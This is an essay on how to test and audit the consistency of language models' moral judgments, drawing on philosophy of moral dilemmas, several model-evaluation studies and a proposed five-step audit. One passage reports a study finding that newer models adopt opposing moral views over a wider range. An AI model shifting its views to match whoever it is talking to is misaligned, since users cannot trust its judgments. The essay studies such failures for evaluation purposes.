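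People's ratings are an imperfect standard. The altered wheelchair sentence still got a positive average rating, so some participants probably missed the changed word too. Other sentences were bizarre, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, and a lower rating may just have reflected confusion. But giving nearly the same rating to freeing the innocent and freeing the guilty is hard to defend. The models are old, so the numbers don't apply to current chatbots, but the design is worth copying.

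Newer models do respond to some changes in a story. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 302 MoralChoice dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. They altered each dilemma in up to three ways: spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with the decision-maker's family. Each model answered every version 60 times, with question form and option order balanced. Most of the changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

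In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people's verdicts shifted about as much as the models' did. People responded most when family was involved (12.2 points) and least when the benefit was spelled out (8.3 points), while most models responded most to the stated benefit. A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily shift as they did, although 20 dilemmas are too few to measure this precisely. Newer OpenAI and Anthropic models shifted less than their predecessors, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more.

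Neither of those trends is obviously better. Terrified screams may add nothing to the facts of a case, and philosophers disagree about whether someone may break a rule for family but not for strangers. A sensitivity test should therefore use changes that almost everyone agrees are relevant, such as whether the prisoners are guilty.

Invariance tests aren't enough on their own. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then added distracting stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories. The lists changed in length, but their content stayed much the same. The result is encouraging, but a model that gave the same template answer to every case would also pass.

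### Coherent outlooks that disagree

Coherence doesn't establish that a moral outlook is correct. A model that always put relatives' safety first and one that always put confidentiality first would each be coherent, but they couldn't both be right about telling the sister. A model that consistently gave less weight to foreigners' interests could be just as coherent.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn's account of how a moral outlook can improve helps explain why incoherence can still be a defect. Blackburn defends quasi-realism, which starts from the idea that moral statements express attitudes instead of describing moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* explains that such a view can treat "Stealing is wrong" as basically "Stealing: Boo!" and still allow people to say that stealing would be wrong whatever anyone thought of it. On Blackburn's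 account, to admit that one of my moral views might be mistaken is, roughly, to admit that I might give it up if my outlook improved. My outlook could improve if I learned more, imagined other people's situations better, or removed a conflict among my attitudes. Incoherence is therefore something to correct, like ignorance and lack of imagination.

Two people might make every such improvement and still disagree, and Blackburn's account then offers no neutral way to say which of them is mistaken. But the reply requires only that an incoherent outlook has something wrong with it, not that coherence settles every dispute.

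The account also suggests how consistency training can go wrong. Someone who notices that they have judged the sister and the brother differently can go back to the facts and ask which verdict was mistaken. Training that rewards agreement merely makes the verdicts match. Suppose that telling either sibling is in fact acceptable, and that the model approves of telling the sister but condemns telling the brother. If training leads it to condemn both, it is more coherent but now wrong about both. Removing an incoherence is an improvement only if it doesn't make the model's outlook worse in other ways.

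### Principles that conflict in a particular case

Before counting contradictions, a tester has to decide whether to include conflicts between duties. In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that duties can conflict without contradicting each other. On her definition, a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them. "Keep patients' secrets" and "warn people of serious risks" are consistent because nurses can always follow both in a world where no patient asks for secrecy about a shared risk. The circumstances of the nurse's case bring these consistent rules into conflict.

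Even a single principle can conflict with itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of Sophie. A guard orders her to choose which of her two children will be killed, and if she refuses, both will die. Her duty to save her child applies equally to each of them.

In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, McConnell (1978) defends the opposite view, that an adequate moral theory must rule out genuine dilemmas. Accepting such dilemmas means giving up plausible principles of deontic logic, the logic of obligation. If the nurse ought to tell and ought to keep the secret, it seems to follow that she ought to do both. But she can't do both, and it is also plausible that nobody ought to do the impossible.

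The tester needs to know which side of this dispute the scoring is based on, but doesn't have to settle it. If a program marks "the nurse has a duty to tell" and "the nurse has a duty of silence" as a contradiction, its scoring is based on McConnell's position. A fairer test would count a contradiction only when the model gives incompatible final verdicts on the same case, or when its principles could never be followed together.

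Sophie's case also shows that matching answers aren't always the right goal. If both children have an equal claim, a model that names whichever child comes first in the prompt shows position bias. But training it to name the same child every time would give it a preference that no fact supports. The better answer is that neither child has the stronger claim.

### Whether abler models are more consistent

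If consistency reliably came with competence, developers could use it to measure moral reasoning without an answer key. Caspar Oesterheld ran a small experiment on this hope, using ratings of critiques of arguments about conceptual questions instead of moral verdicts. Models rated a set of critiques and 398 reworded versions of them, 20 to 40 times each. If x̄ and ȳ are the average ratings of two versions, s²ₓ and s²ᵧ the variances of single ratings, and n the number of ratings of each version, Oesterheld estimated the effect of the wording as:

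(x̄ − ȳ)² − (s²ₓ + s²ᵧ)/n

The second term removes the part of the squared difference that sampling noise would produce. In the nurse case, with approval rates of 60% and 40% and 20 answers to each wording, the squared difference would average 0.064. Noise accounts for 0.024 of that, which leaves 0.04, the square of the true gap. Oesterheld then divided the result by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset, so that a model couldn't score well by giving everything the same rating.

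Across 32 models, those that ranked the critiques less accurately also tended to be less consistent. The correlation was 0.38, or 0.19 with one extreme outlier included. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent. For developers, the more useful question is whether making one model more consistent also makes it more accurate. Oesterheld tried 116 combinations of prompt and temperature with GPT-5 Nano, and inconsistency correlated with inaccuracy at 0.24. In a similar but incomplete test with Claude 3 Haiku, the correlation was 0.03. Even at 0.24, consistency accounts for only about 6% of the variation in accuracy, so it would be a weak reward to train on alone.

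The evidence about moral questions is mixed. In the two studies of preferences in general, larger models had fewer circular preferences. But *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) presented models with moral views at varying distances from their own and found that newer models tended to adopt opposing views over a wider range, so developers can't assume a newer model will be steadier.

### An audit in five steps

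An audit needs a copy of the model from before the training and, ideally, a control model fine-tuned on the same number of its own unselected answers. Without the control, the developer can't separate the effects of consistency training from those of ordinary fine-tuning. All three models should answer every test prompt repeatedly so the tester can subtract the noise.

1. Try new kinds of variation. If the training swapped "acceptable" and "wrong", test reversed options, letter labels, a different narrator and another language. It counts against the training if flips fall only on the trained swap, and counts more heavily if they rise elsewhere.

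2. Change facts that matter. Write these cases before the training and have people agree on which way each verdict should move. In one version the sister already knows about the gene, and in another the nurse tells a curious neighbour instead of the sister. Suppose the training cuts the average effect of a rewording on approval from 20 points to 5, but also cuts the effect of a relevant fact from 50 points to 20. The flip rate has improved, but the model has lost more than half of its response to the facts, and that counts against the training.

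3. Tell both sides of a conflict. Give the model each flatmate's account in a separate conversation, with the same facts in both, and then a neutral account. The training has failed here if the model still blames the absent flatmate both times as often as before. A falling flip rate on paraphrases could even mean that it sides with each narrator more reliably.

4. Look for contradictions across cases. Compare the sister with the brother, check rankings for circles, and apply each principle the model states to several other cases. Reviewers who don't know which model gave which verdict should judge the contradictions that disappeared. If the model mostly resolved them by adopting the verdict that reviewers find worse, the added coherence counts against the training.

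5. Check that divided judgments are still reported as divided. Use cases where the original model's balanced answers were near 50% or where human annotators split. A model can flip less simply by becoming more decisive, even if the wording pulls on it as strongly as before. It can also flip less by avoiding fragile verdicts. In the Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, "no one at fault" flipped six times as often as "other party at fault", so a model that learned always to blame somebody might look steadier. The tester should compare how often each verdict appears before and after training, and read what the model tells users about close cases. Confident verdicts where people remain divided, with no new argument to support them, count against the training.

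A failure in the first step mainly limits what the developer can claim, as long as flips haven't risen elsewhere. The developer has reason to go back to the original model if the trained one has lost sensitivity to relevant facts or now gives a confident answer to an open question, no matter how much the flip rate has improved.
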